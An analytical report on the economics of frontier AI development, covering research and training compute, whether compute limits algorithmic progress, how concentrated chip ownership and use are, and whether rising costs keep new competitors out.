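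OpenAI did not reduce its research spending when it trained GPT-5, a smaller model than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that the company's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and OpenAI's accounts later suggested that the 2025 figure was higher. GPT-5 was cheaper to train but probably more expensive to develop. Counting only final training runs would therefore suggest that OpenAI used less compute in a year when its spending on research compute nearly doubled.

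Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training could not stay cheap for long. GPT-6.2 Astra's much lower loss is consistent with a larger training run, but better algorithms could also have lowered the loss.

### Whether better algorithms need larger runs

Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example based on mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a model processes each token. In the example, the design might improve efficiency by 10% in a run of 10^20 FLOP but fourfold in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

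The scaling law shows how this could happen. Suppose a new algorithm changes the exponent from −0.05 to −0.055 and matches the old algorithm at a small amount of compute. With 1,000 times that amount, the new algorithm is twice as efficient as the old one, and with a million times, four times as efficient. Measuring the same algorithm at the larger scale would therefore show more algorithmic progress.

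Researchers disagree about how many algorithmic improvements help more at larger scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that changes in the exponents of scaling laws had contributed very little, but it assumed that gains were the same at every scale because there was too little data to test this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that gains in efficiency depend heavily on scale, so larger developers have benefited more from them. If so, limits on compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

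If algorithmic gains do depend on scale, the contributions of compute and algorithms can't be fully separated. In Davidson's example, a developer that adopted the new design and then built much larger models would count most of the fourfold improvement as algorithmic progress, even though it needed the larger runs to get it. Developers might also overlook such designs because their small experiments would show only a 10% gain.

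Private know-how is harder to separate from scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites work by Mertens and colleagues on innovations that a leading developer can keep from the rest of the industry. These may depend on secret algorithms, data that only one company has, or methods that suit its own models and machines. An outsider who compares capability with training compute will count all of these as algorithmic progress, along with published methods.

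The benchmark scores limit how large any company's secret advantage could have been in late 2025. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models, including ones from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, scored within about 0.2 points of one another, which is less than five months of progress at 0.55 points a year. But a company with worse algorithms could have made up for them with more compute, so similar scores do not prove that the companies knew the same things.

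### What slower spending would do

The effect of slower spending depends on what drives algorithmic progress. If algorithms kept improving at the recent pace while training compute stopped growing, Ho and colleagues' figures imply that capability would rise by about 0.3 points a year instead of 0.55, or just over half as fast.

Whitfill and colleagues expect a much sharper slowdown. They study METR's time horizon, which measures software tasks by how long they take a person and gives the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, it depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and algorithms improve only through experiments that use compute. Because new ideas get harder to find, a developer needs more and more compute for experiments to keep algorithms improving at the same rate.

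If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the result is simple:

Growth of the time horizon = *c* × growth of research compute

The constant *c* combines the direct effect of larger training runs with the indirect effect of more experiments. Because the growth rates are logarithmic, slowing compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year would halve the horizon's growth rate, so the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven. If compute stopped growing, progress would eventually slow almost to a halt.

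OpenAI's research compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025, so *c* was close to one. In the earlier calculation, spending stays flat and the world's computing power grows 4.5-fold in three years. If developers kept their share of that total, under the model the time horizon would also grow about 4.5-fold, compared with about 35-fold on the old trend. A time horizon of eight hours would grow to 36 hours rather than 280.

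Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. AI would then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years, because systems reach that milestone later and more of the wait falls in the slow period. OpenAI raised its planned spending again in 2026, so these dates are probably too late even if the model is right.

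Whitfill and colleagues tested the direct effect of training compute. Time horizons rose with compute at similar rates within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families across about four orders of magnitude, though the gains leveled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. They did not test whether compute drives algorithmic progress. Research staff grew while compute and time horizons were both growing steadily, so the historical trend cannot show whether compute or staff mattered more.

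### Can researchers replace experiments?

Researchers can save compute by designing experiments more carefully or by learning from smaller ones. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If *σ* is above one, people can increasingly take the place of compute, but if it is below one, a shortage of compute eventually holds back research however many people work on it.

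The table shows how much research effort would grow if a company had more researchers but the same compute, assuming both inputs start out equally important.

| Elasticity (*σ*) | Ten times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6-fold | 330-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 0 | no change | no change |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity *σ* from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee, which gave an estimate of 2.58.

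They then allowed for the growing size of frontier models. An experiment that costs 1% as much as a training run becomes more expensive as the runs get larger, even if each operation gets cheaper. Measured this way, the price of a useful experiment rose faster than wages, but companies still spent a larger share of their money on experiments. This suggests that people cannot replace experiments. The estimated elasticity of substitution between the two was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

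The data do not show which of these answers is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. But OpenAI's "training" category included much more than final runs, and the true ratio may have changed over time. They warn that such a change could make the second estimate badly wrong.

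The answer probably depends on the kind of research. Finding a better way to analyze existing results may take almost no extra compute, but testing a design whose benefits appear only at 10^25 FLOP takes a large run, however clever the researchers are. If many important algorithms depend on scale, the lower elasticity is more plausible, because small experiments will not show which ones work.

### Could automated research keep progress fast on fixed compute?

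AI systems that can do AI research might greatly increase the supply of research labor without new data centers. Better algorithms would let a company run more copies of these systems on the same chips, and those copies could find still better algorithms. Many researchers call a rapid acceleration of this kind a software intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu show that a software intelligence explosion requires more than AI that can do a researcher's job. If labor can replace compute, the gains from better AI must also outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If labor cannot replace compute, ideas would have to become easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider implausible. In their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues assume that only compute limits algorithmic progress. That assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, so their forecast is not evidence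 against one.

People could also hold research back if AI can do only part of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most that research capacity can grow when compute is unlimited but people must do some of the tasks:

Maximum capacity = human labor ÷ (1 − *α*)^(1 ÷ (1 − *σ*))

Here *α* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *σ* measures how easily one task can replace another. With *σ* at 0.5, AI that can do half the tasks raises capacity at most fourfold. The last few tasks left to people matter a great deal, because the limit rises to 100-fold when AI can do 90% of the tasks and to 10,000-fold at 99%.

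*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds several other possible bottlenecks, including data, compute to train the next model, and compute to run the AI researchers. When a company has a fixed number of chips, each chip that runs an AI researcher is unavailable for experiments.

Davidson argues that scale-dependent algorithms weaken the case for an explosion only slightly. The case depends on *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. When *r* is above one, each round of improvement makes the next one faster. Estimates of *r* come from years when training runs were getting larger, so they may include gains that would not appear if compute were fixed.

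His invented example shows the size of the error. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3×10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10^26 FLOP, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. But at 10^25 FLOP, the amount used in 2025, they are only 2.5 times as efficient, a gain about a quarter smaller on a logarithmic scale.

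A reduction of that size matters more when *r* is close to one. It would cut an estimate of 2 to about 1.5, which still allows an explosion, but it would cut an estimate of 1.2 to about 0.9, which is too low for one. Davidson believes that companies compare their algorithms every few months, before training runs have grown much. Estimates that cover longer periods would need a larger correction.

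The best evidence so far that AI research is speeding up comes from Anthropic, but the company's compute also grew. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic's compute expense in the first half of 2026 was nearly four times what it had been a year earlier, so the extra compute may explain some of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot examine this closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

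Davidson suggests that companies retrain models using their newest algorithms and the previous year's amount of compute, then publish how much better those algorithms perform than the previous year's. The results would show how much progress remains when training runs stop growing, though not how much compute the companies used to find those algorithms.

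## How concentrated is AI development?

A few companies own most of the world's AI chips, but other companies often use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, while Google and Meta own many chips that their AI laboratories do not use. How concentrated AI development looks therefore depends on whether one counts the owners of computing power, the developers that use it or the companies that release notable models. Chip design and manufacturing are more concentrated than any of these.

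### Owners of AI chips

The five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose between early 2024 and the end of 2025. It went from 63% to 71% in one Epoch AI estimate and from about 60% to about two-thirds in Epoch AI's newsletter. Because these figures differ, the rise is better established than the exact share.

The table shows the largest owners at the end of 2025. The figures for Google and China come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and those for CoreWeave and SpaceX from Epoch AI's methodology. The other four are Epoch AI estimates quoted in an article reposted on longform.social.

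| Owner | Million H100-equivalents | Share of about 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 13% |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| SpaceX | 0.55 | 3% |
| All Chinese companies | just over 1 | just over 5% |

Google leads in computing power because the chips it designs itself, called TPUs, supply about three-quarters of its total. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts each chip into H100-equivalents by its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, and chips with the same peak speed can differ in memory and software.

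China's share has fallen over time. That share excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. At the top of that range, Chinese companies would own about 13% of the world total. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which count as belonging to the cloud companies there.

Nvidia's sales suggest that ownership may have spread out somewhat in 2026. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion (56%) of the $107.6 billion in data center products Nvidia sold in the quarter it reported in November, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to other data center customers rose 195% in a year, to $47.5 billion. The reported growth rates imply that hyperscalers' share was about 69% a year earlier.

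That fall is probably overstated. Nvidia said its top five customers made up slightly over half of data center revenue in the quarter to January 2026, which is hard to reconcile with 69% one quarter earlier unless its categories changed. The share has not fallen recently either, and was 55% in the quarter reported in August, based on figures in Estrada (2026), *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from…*. Nvidia's sales also exclude the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

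Even if more companies own AI chips, the number of companies using them may not grow. CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds" (smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI chips), got 45% of its revenue from one customer and 20% from another in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI is almost certain that these were Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Developers that use the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The table also includes Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2024.

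| Million H100-equivalents | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range, 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 4.5-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 3.8-fold |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 5.7-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 4.0-fold |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 3.0-fold |
| Total | 1.47 | 6.13 | – | 4.2-fold |

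The five developers together used about 38% of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably in operation. Under Epoch AI's lower estimate of 12 million, Google and Meta would also have had fewer working chips, and the five developers' share would be about 47%. Their combined use grew 4.2-fold in 2025 while the world's stock of chips tripled, so their share is rising.

The estimates vary in quality because the companies disclose different things. For OpenAI, Epoch AI starts from the 1.9 gigawatts of capacity the company has disclosed. It assumes that OpenAI's chips match the mix Nvidia was selling when OpenAI added each block of capacity. The mix matters because one megawatt can run about 690 H100s, or enough newer GB200 chips to equal about 1,210 H100s. As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents,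 close to the 1.74 million in the table.

The estimate for Anthropic is based on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of power capacity. Epoch AI multiplies this by about 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a lower rate than it uses for OpenAI because Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's less efficient Trainium2 chips. A competitor's estimate is weak evidence, and this one implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for it.

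For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts from the chips that Google owns:

4.98 million owned × 69% in operation × 46% used by DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million

Epoch AI's estimate that DeepMind's models use 46% of Google's machine-learning compute is largely guesswork. Half of that compute goes to Google's cloud division, and Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of that half and 57% of the other. Alphabet's accounts offer some support for a large DeepMind share. They include $16.8 billion for "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025, mostly shared AI research, an amount equal to nearly 90% of OpenAI's research and development expense.

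The method for Meta is similar and assigns about half of its working chips to the AI laboratory. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because SpaceX has disclosed the number of chips in its Colossus data centers.

OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is therefore too small to be meaningful, but both probably had more compute than Anthropic. The order of the companies below them may have changed since. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2. SpaceXAI still had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, because its parent was building quickly.

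### One index, several markets

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. Squaring gives large companies more weight than small ones.

A market is "highly concentrated" under the 2023 US merger guidelines if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800, according to Mercatus Center's *Decoding the 2023 FTC and DOJ Merger Guidelines*. The earlier guidelines set the threshold for presuming a merger illegal at 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

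The table works out the index for the five developers in two ways, using unrounded shares.

| | Share of the five developers' compute | Squared | Share of 16 million in operation | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28.4% | 809 | 10.9% | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | 25.8% | 668 | 9.9% | 98 |
| Anthropic | 19.4% | 377 | 7.4% | 55 |
| Meta | 16.3% | 264 | 6.2% | 39 |
| SpaceXAI | 10.0% | 101 | 3.8% | 15 |
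| Index | | about 2,220 | | about 325 |

The score of 2,220 is above the 1,800 threshold, but any market of five companies would be, because the lowest possible score for five is 2,000, when all have equal shares. The result therefore comes almost entirely from the decision to count only these five developers. That decision makes sense if customers who need the most capable models would not consider any other developer, but it makes less sense for customers who would accept a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

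Measuring against all operating compute instead shows how much of a scarce resource the leading developers have taken. The score of 325 is a minimum because including any other user would raise it. Counting all the compute that Google and Meta use for their own products, including search and advertising, raises the five companies' contribution to about 525. But a low score does not mean that newcomers can use the rest of the compute. For example, Meta's recommendation systems occupy chips that nobody else can rent.

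Concentration of ownership falls between the two. The seven companies in the table of owners contribute about 1,260, which is below the threshold. This figure is more relevant to a developer looking for a cloud company to rent from, although it includes Meta, which has no large cloud business.

Whether a merger is presumed illegal can depend on which total is used to calculate the companies' shares. Under the guidelines, regulators presume a merger illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. Combining two companies raises the index by twice the product of their shares. If Anthropic bought SpaceXAI, the index for the five would rise by about 390 (2 × 19.4 × 10.0), far more than 100. Measured against all operating compute, it would rise by only 57. Regulators would normally use shares of sales rather than compute, so neither calculation predicts what they would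 decide.

Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, the index for the five developers rose only slightly, from about 2,200 to 2,220. Anthropic gained share mostly from Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. The five developers' contribution to the broader index roughly doubled because their share of the world's compute grew. OpenAI and Anthropic can keep gaining share only while other users still have compute for them to take over.

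### Companies, countries and universities

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, or 92%, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). Companies and universities produced another five together, and universities working without a company produced one. The companies' share has grown steadily over the past decade.

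OpenAI released 19 of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, together 44% of the total. The database's curators choose models that advanced the state of the art, were historically important or are frequently cited. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for all the organizations is only about 900, but it counts a specialized model as much as GPT-5, so it is a poor measure of how many organizations can build the most capable systems.

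American institutions contributed to 50 of the notable models and Chinese institutions to 30. Stanford HAI's web summary gives 59 and 35, which is almost the same ratio. Chinese companies own about a twentieth of the world's AI compute, but Chinese institutions help produce nearly a third of its notable models. Unrecorded chips explain part of the gap, and American models generally take more compute to train. Even so, a country's share of compute is a poor predictor of how many notable models it produces.

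The United States had 55% of hyperscale data center capacity in late 2025, up from 52% three years earlier. CIO Dive reports these estimates from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. They cover ordinary cloud computing as well as AI.

AI companies have far more computing power than universities. A training run of the size used earlier to estimate the cost of GPT-4o would take 46.8 million hours on one H100. A university with 1,000 H100s would need more than five years to complete it. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have completed it in a little over a day if all its chips could work on it at once.

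Universities can still study models that others have trained, but companies limit this research too. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and released it as open source for four. Without the code, outside researchers cannot easily reproduce a result or find out which part of the training produced it.

Small organizations can build capable models with limited resources. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI built Olmo 3.1 Think, a model with 32 billion parameters, by carefully selecting and cleaning its training data. SpaceXAI's Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters. Stanford HAI calls the two models' results comparable on several tests, though its chart of a mathematics competition shows an Olmo 3 model at 78% and Grok 4 at 93%. The Allen Institute's work shows that good research does not require a frontier developer's budget, but the institute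 is still not at the frontier.

### Designers and manufacturers of chips

Chip design is much more concentrated than chip ownership. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 65%. Google's TPUs made up another 19%. These two shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of more than 4,500. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75% in its latest quarter, which suggests that customers have few good alternatives, although the chip shortage also helps Nvidia charge more.

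Google's share of the total was about 14% at the end of 2024, so concentration in chip design probably fell a little in 2025. Microsoft and Meta also have their own chip programs but produce far fewer chips than Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI.

Companies that design their own AI chips still depend on another company to make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures almost every leading AI chip, including those of Nvidia and its competitor AMD, so the concentration index for manufacturing is close to its maximum of 10,000. TSMC's expansion in the United States began operating in 2025, which reduces the industry's dependence on Taiwan but not on TSMC. If the three leading makers of high-bandwidth memory supplied that whole market, its index would be at least 3,333.

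## Do rising costs keep new competitors out?

Rising costs make it very hard for a new company to lead in AI, but companies with much less money still follow a few months behind. Whether those followers count as competitors depends on how much extra customers will pay for the best model, and on whether a company that is always behind can earn enough to stay in business.

### Fixed costs and economies of scale

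A model costs the same to develop whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year on research and $1 to serve each unit of use. If one sells 5 billion units a year and the other sells 20 billion, their average costs per unit are $3 and $1.50. At a price of $2, the larger developer would make $10 billion a year and the smaller one would lose $5 billion.

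Korinek and Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that AI has large economies of scale. They add that one model can serve many industries, so a developer can spread its research cost over all of them. Researchers also prefer employers with plenty of computing power, so a newcomer has to pay extra to hire them.

These economies are weaker when serving customers is expensive. OpenAI's cost of revenue was 57% of its revenue in 2025. Anthropic spent only about 15% of its revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2026, though the two companies may not count the same costs.

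### Why a larger market may not have room for more companies

The economist John Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), explained why some industries stay concentrated however large they grow. His theory is about sunk costs, which a company cannot recover if it leaves the market. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, give the formula for a simple version:

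Number of companies = √(market size ÷ fixed cost)

In this version, all companies sell the same product, and each new competitor drives prices down. The profit margin before fixed costs is one divided by the number of companies. The table applies this to a market worth $400 billion a year, where each company has fixed costs of $25 billion a year.

| Companies | Revenue of each | Profit margin | Profit of each, before fixed cost |
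|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $133 billion | 33% | $44 billion |
| 4 | $100 billion | 25% | $25 billion |
| 5 | $80 billion | 20% | $16 billion |

In a $400 billion market where each company has a fixed cost of $25 billion, four companies can just cover that cost but five cannot, so a fifth stays out. If the market grows to $1.6 trillion and the fixed cost stays the same, there is room for eight. If rivalry also raises the fixed cost to $100 billion, there is still room for only four.

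Technology sets some fixed costs, such as the price of the smallest workable factory, but companies choose how much to spend on others, such as research and advertising. They tend to spend more on these as the market grows because there is more to win. AI research is mostly this second kind of cost. The technology did not require OpenAI to spend $19 billion on research and development in 2025, but a developer that spends much less than its rivals risks falling behind.

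In *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, Robinson and Chiang (1996) tested the theory on data from other industries and found support for most of it. Industries that compete through research or advertising had a higher minimum concentration than other industries, and that minimum fell more slowly as markets grew.

High concentration of this kind need not harm customers. In Ford and Stern's simulation, companies start competing on quality once the market has room for about three of them. As the market grows further, the number of companies slowly falls and prices rise, but quality rises faster, so customers get more for their money. The simulation does not cover Korinek and Vipra's larger worry that control of very capable AI would also give a few companies political and social power.

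### How many developers the AI market can support

Korinek and Vipra wrote in November 2024 that growing investment requirements were quickly reducing the number of developers that a market of a given size could support. But the market was growing too, and they could not tell whether it would grow faster than the investment requirements.

So far revenue has grown faster than costs. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was $17.7 billion in 2025 and will probably be about $90 billion in 2026, five times as much. OpenAI's research and development expense rose from $19.2 billion in 2025 to an annual rate of $34 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Even if that expense triples over the full year, it will have grown more slowly than the two companies' revenue.

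But the market is still small for the number of developers in it. With revenue of $90 billion and a fixed cost of $34 billion, Sutton's formula implies room for fewer than two developers. Five developers with that fixed cost would need a market of about $860 billion a year, nearly two and a half times the revenue OpenAI expects to earn in 2030. This calculation is too pessimistic because it leaves out revenue from Google and others and assumes that all models are alike. Even so, it suggests that investors and parent companies are funding more developers than customer revenue could currently support.

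Several smaller developers have already given up their independence. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI, in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing was an important reason for all three deals.

An established developer can also keep rivals out by charging less. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a rival that enters only if it would win the customer and earn more than its cost of entry. When that cost is moderate, the established developer does best to commit to a price low enough to make entry unprofitable. If it expects no rival in any case, it charges a high price. The model is theoretical and uses no real price data, but it shows that low prices do not prove that a market is open. Korinek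 and Vipra noted that prices in 2024 barely covered the cost of serving customers, and took this as a sign of fierce competition.

### How followers catch up cheaply

A newcomer does not have to repeat everything the leaders have paid for. If each year better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a sixth and a dollar buys 45% more compute, matching the result of a $400 million training run would cost about $46 million a year later and $5 million the year after. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which considers whether countries could build their own AI, concludes that a determined state can always build last year's model, though its adversaries may have something better by then.

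Followers can also skip experiments that failed elsewhere. Denain and Wu list several ways followers learn what works, including published papers, rumors, and studying how a leader's model behaves. Even knowing that something is possible helps a company decide what to try.

The most direct method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, spent months training a coding model on Claude's output, according to 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026), a Chinese account of SpaceX's rental business. After Anthropic cut off its access, xAI's engineers continued through personal accounts and a middleman.

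MiniMax and Z.ai show that companies following the leaders can spend far less than they do. OpenAI's research compute budget for 2024 was about 35 times MiniMax's $141 million and 23 times Z.ai's $216 million, although both Chinese budgets cover slightly later periods, when computing was cheaper. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies that copy others need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take a larger share of their research compute. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and a comparison of only three companies with wide margins of error is weak evidence either way.

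The most famous example of cheap catch-up is R1, a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in January 2025. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that R1 exposed the weakness of the leaders' position because it matched or exceeded OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. That figure covers training alone. If training took a tenth of DeepSeek's research compute, as final runs did at OpenAI, the total would have been nearer $60 million, about 1% of OpenAI's $5 billion.

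The cost gap between leading and following may become much wider. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) projects that by 2030 a frontier training run will cost $18 billion to $38 billion, while reaching "good enough" capability will cost about $5 million. The higher frontier estimate assumes that a memory shortage slows the fall in computing costs to 10% a year. Both frontier estimates start from a cost of $1.5 billion in 2026, which looks too high for most of Anthropic's models that year. The $5 million is for a "good enough" model, not one that matches the 2030 frontier.

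### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lower the cost of entry because other companies can start from a capable model instead of training their own. In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4, which had been unmatched a little over a year earlier. Several of those models were free to download.

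The table shows how long after the leading closed models the best open-weight models reached a similar level.

| Model or group of models | What the estimate covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Leading open-weight models, earlier estimate | General capability | 3 months |
| Leading open-weight models since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General capability | 8 months |
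| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity, as of October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Scores that closed models reached earlier, as of December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Scores that closed models reached earlier, as of December 2026 | 177 days |

The first two estimates are averages from Epoch AI, which put the lag at three months and later at four. The DeepSeek figure comes from CAISI, a US government center that tests AI models, as reported by FutureSearch. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers GLM-5.3, also from Z.ai. The latest figures are from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

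FutureSearch notes that the lag seems longer on less public tests, perhaps because developers can prepare for the well-known ones. Three to eight months is therefore a fair range for the lag in general capability. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, was well ahead of Amazon, the world's largest capex spender, so spending does not determine the ranking of open-weight models.

Customers have begun to use open models for serious work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think that nobody used R1 for anything of economic value, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. By August 2026, Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March.

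### Can a follower earn enough to stay in the race?

Catching up once is not enough, because the leaders keep moving. A follower has to pay for a new model every few months and recover the cost before that model is out of date. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) states the condition for training a model at all:

(Price − cost of serving) × lifetime usage ≥ training cost

A follower spends less on training, but it usually has to charge less too. If its model's weights are free to download, other companies can sell the same model, which pushes the price toward the cost of serving it.

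As a rough test of the condition, the table compares three developers' spending on research compute with the revenue they had left after paying to serve their customers.

| | Revenue | Cost of serving customers | Left over | Research compute | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $27 million | $9 million | $18 million | $183 million | 10% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $38 million | $15 million | $142 million | 11% |
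| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $2.7 billion | $1.8 billion | $4.1 billion | 44% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $2.4 billion | $13.9 billion | $9.7 billion, probably with pay | 143% |

In 2025 customers paid for only about a tenth of the two followers' research compute, and investors paid for the rest. Anthropic's customers paid for less than half of its research compute in 2025, but six months later their payments exceeded its full cost. A young company with a low share will therefore not necessarily fail. But Anthropic's models were at or near the frontier when its share rose this quickly, and no follower has yet shown that it can do the same with models that are behind.

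Followers also threaten the leaders' income. Cloutier and colleagues describe a widespread fear that cheap open models will turn AI into a commodity and destroy the margins that pay for frontier research. This has not happened yet. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in about $23 billion in four months, before subtracting the cost of serving customers. That is more than it would spend on research and development in a year at its first-half rate, so even a short lead can be very valuable while customers insist on the best model.

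### Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Meta

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In October 2026, its Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's capability index, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic reached that position with rented computers, and its capital spending in the first half of 2026 was under half a billion dollars.

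This shows that a developer does not need to own data centers, but entry may still be expensive. Anthropic started when training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars at most. It has since signed obligations of $900.9 billion, and it must pay most of that even if it falls behind its competitors. Renting normally lets a company avoid sunk costs, but contracts this long do not.

Elon Musk founded SpaceXAI as xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 model ranked among the best models from the top three developers on a leaderboard where people compare models' answers. This seemed at first to show that newcomers could challenge the leaders if they were willing to spend enough, and Korinek and Vipra cited it as evidence of that.

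By late 2026 Musk was telling staff that the company trailed its rivals. In August he briefly renamed a group chat of engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to IT之家's summary of a New York Times report. He also made some engineers justify their chip use every week.

SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five frontier developers at the end of 2025, about half as much as Anthropic, so a lack of scale may explain part of its trouble. But it also used its chips badly. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of delays and mismatched chips when the company tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. 虎嗅网 reports that the company moved Grok's training elsewhere and left many chips idle. By May 2026 many senior people had left, including eight co-founders, and the pretraining team had shrunk from more than 20 people to fewer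 than five. Someone had also deleted important training data by mistake.

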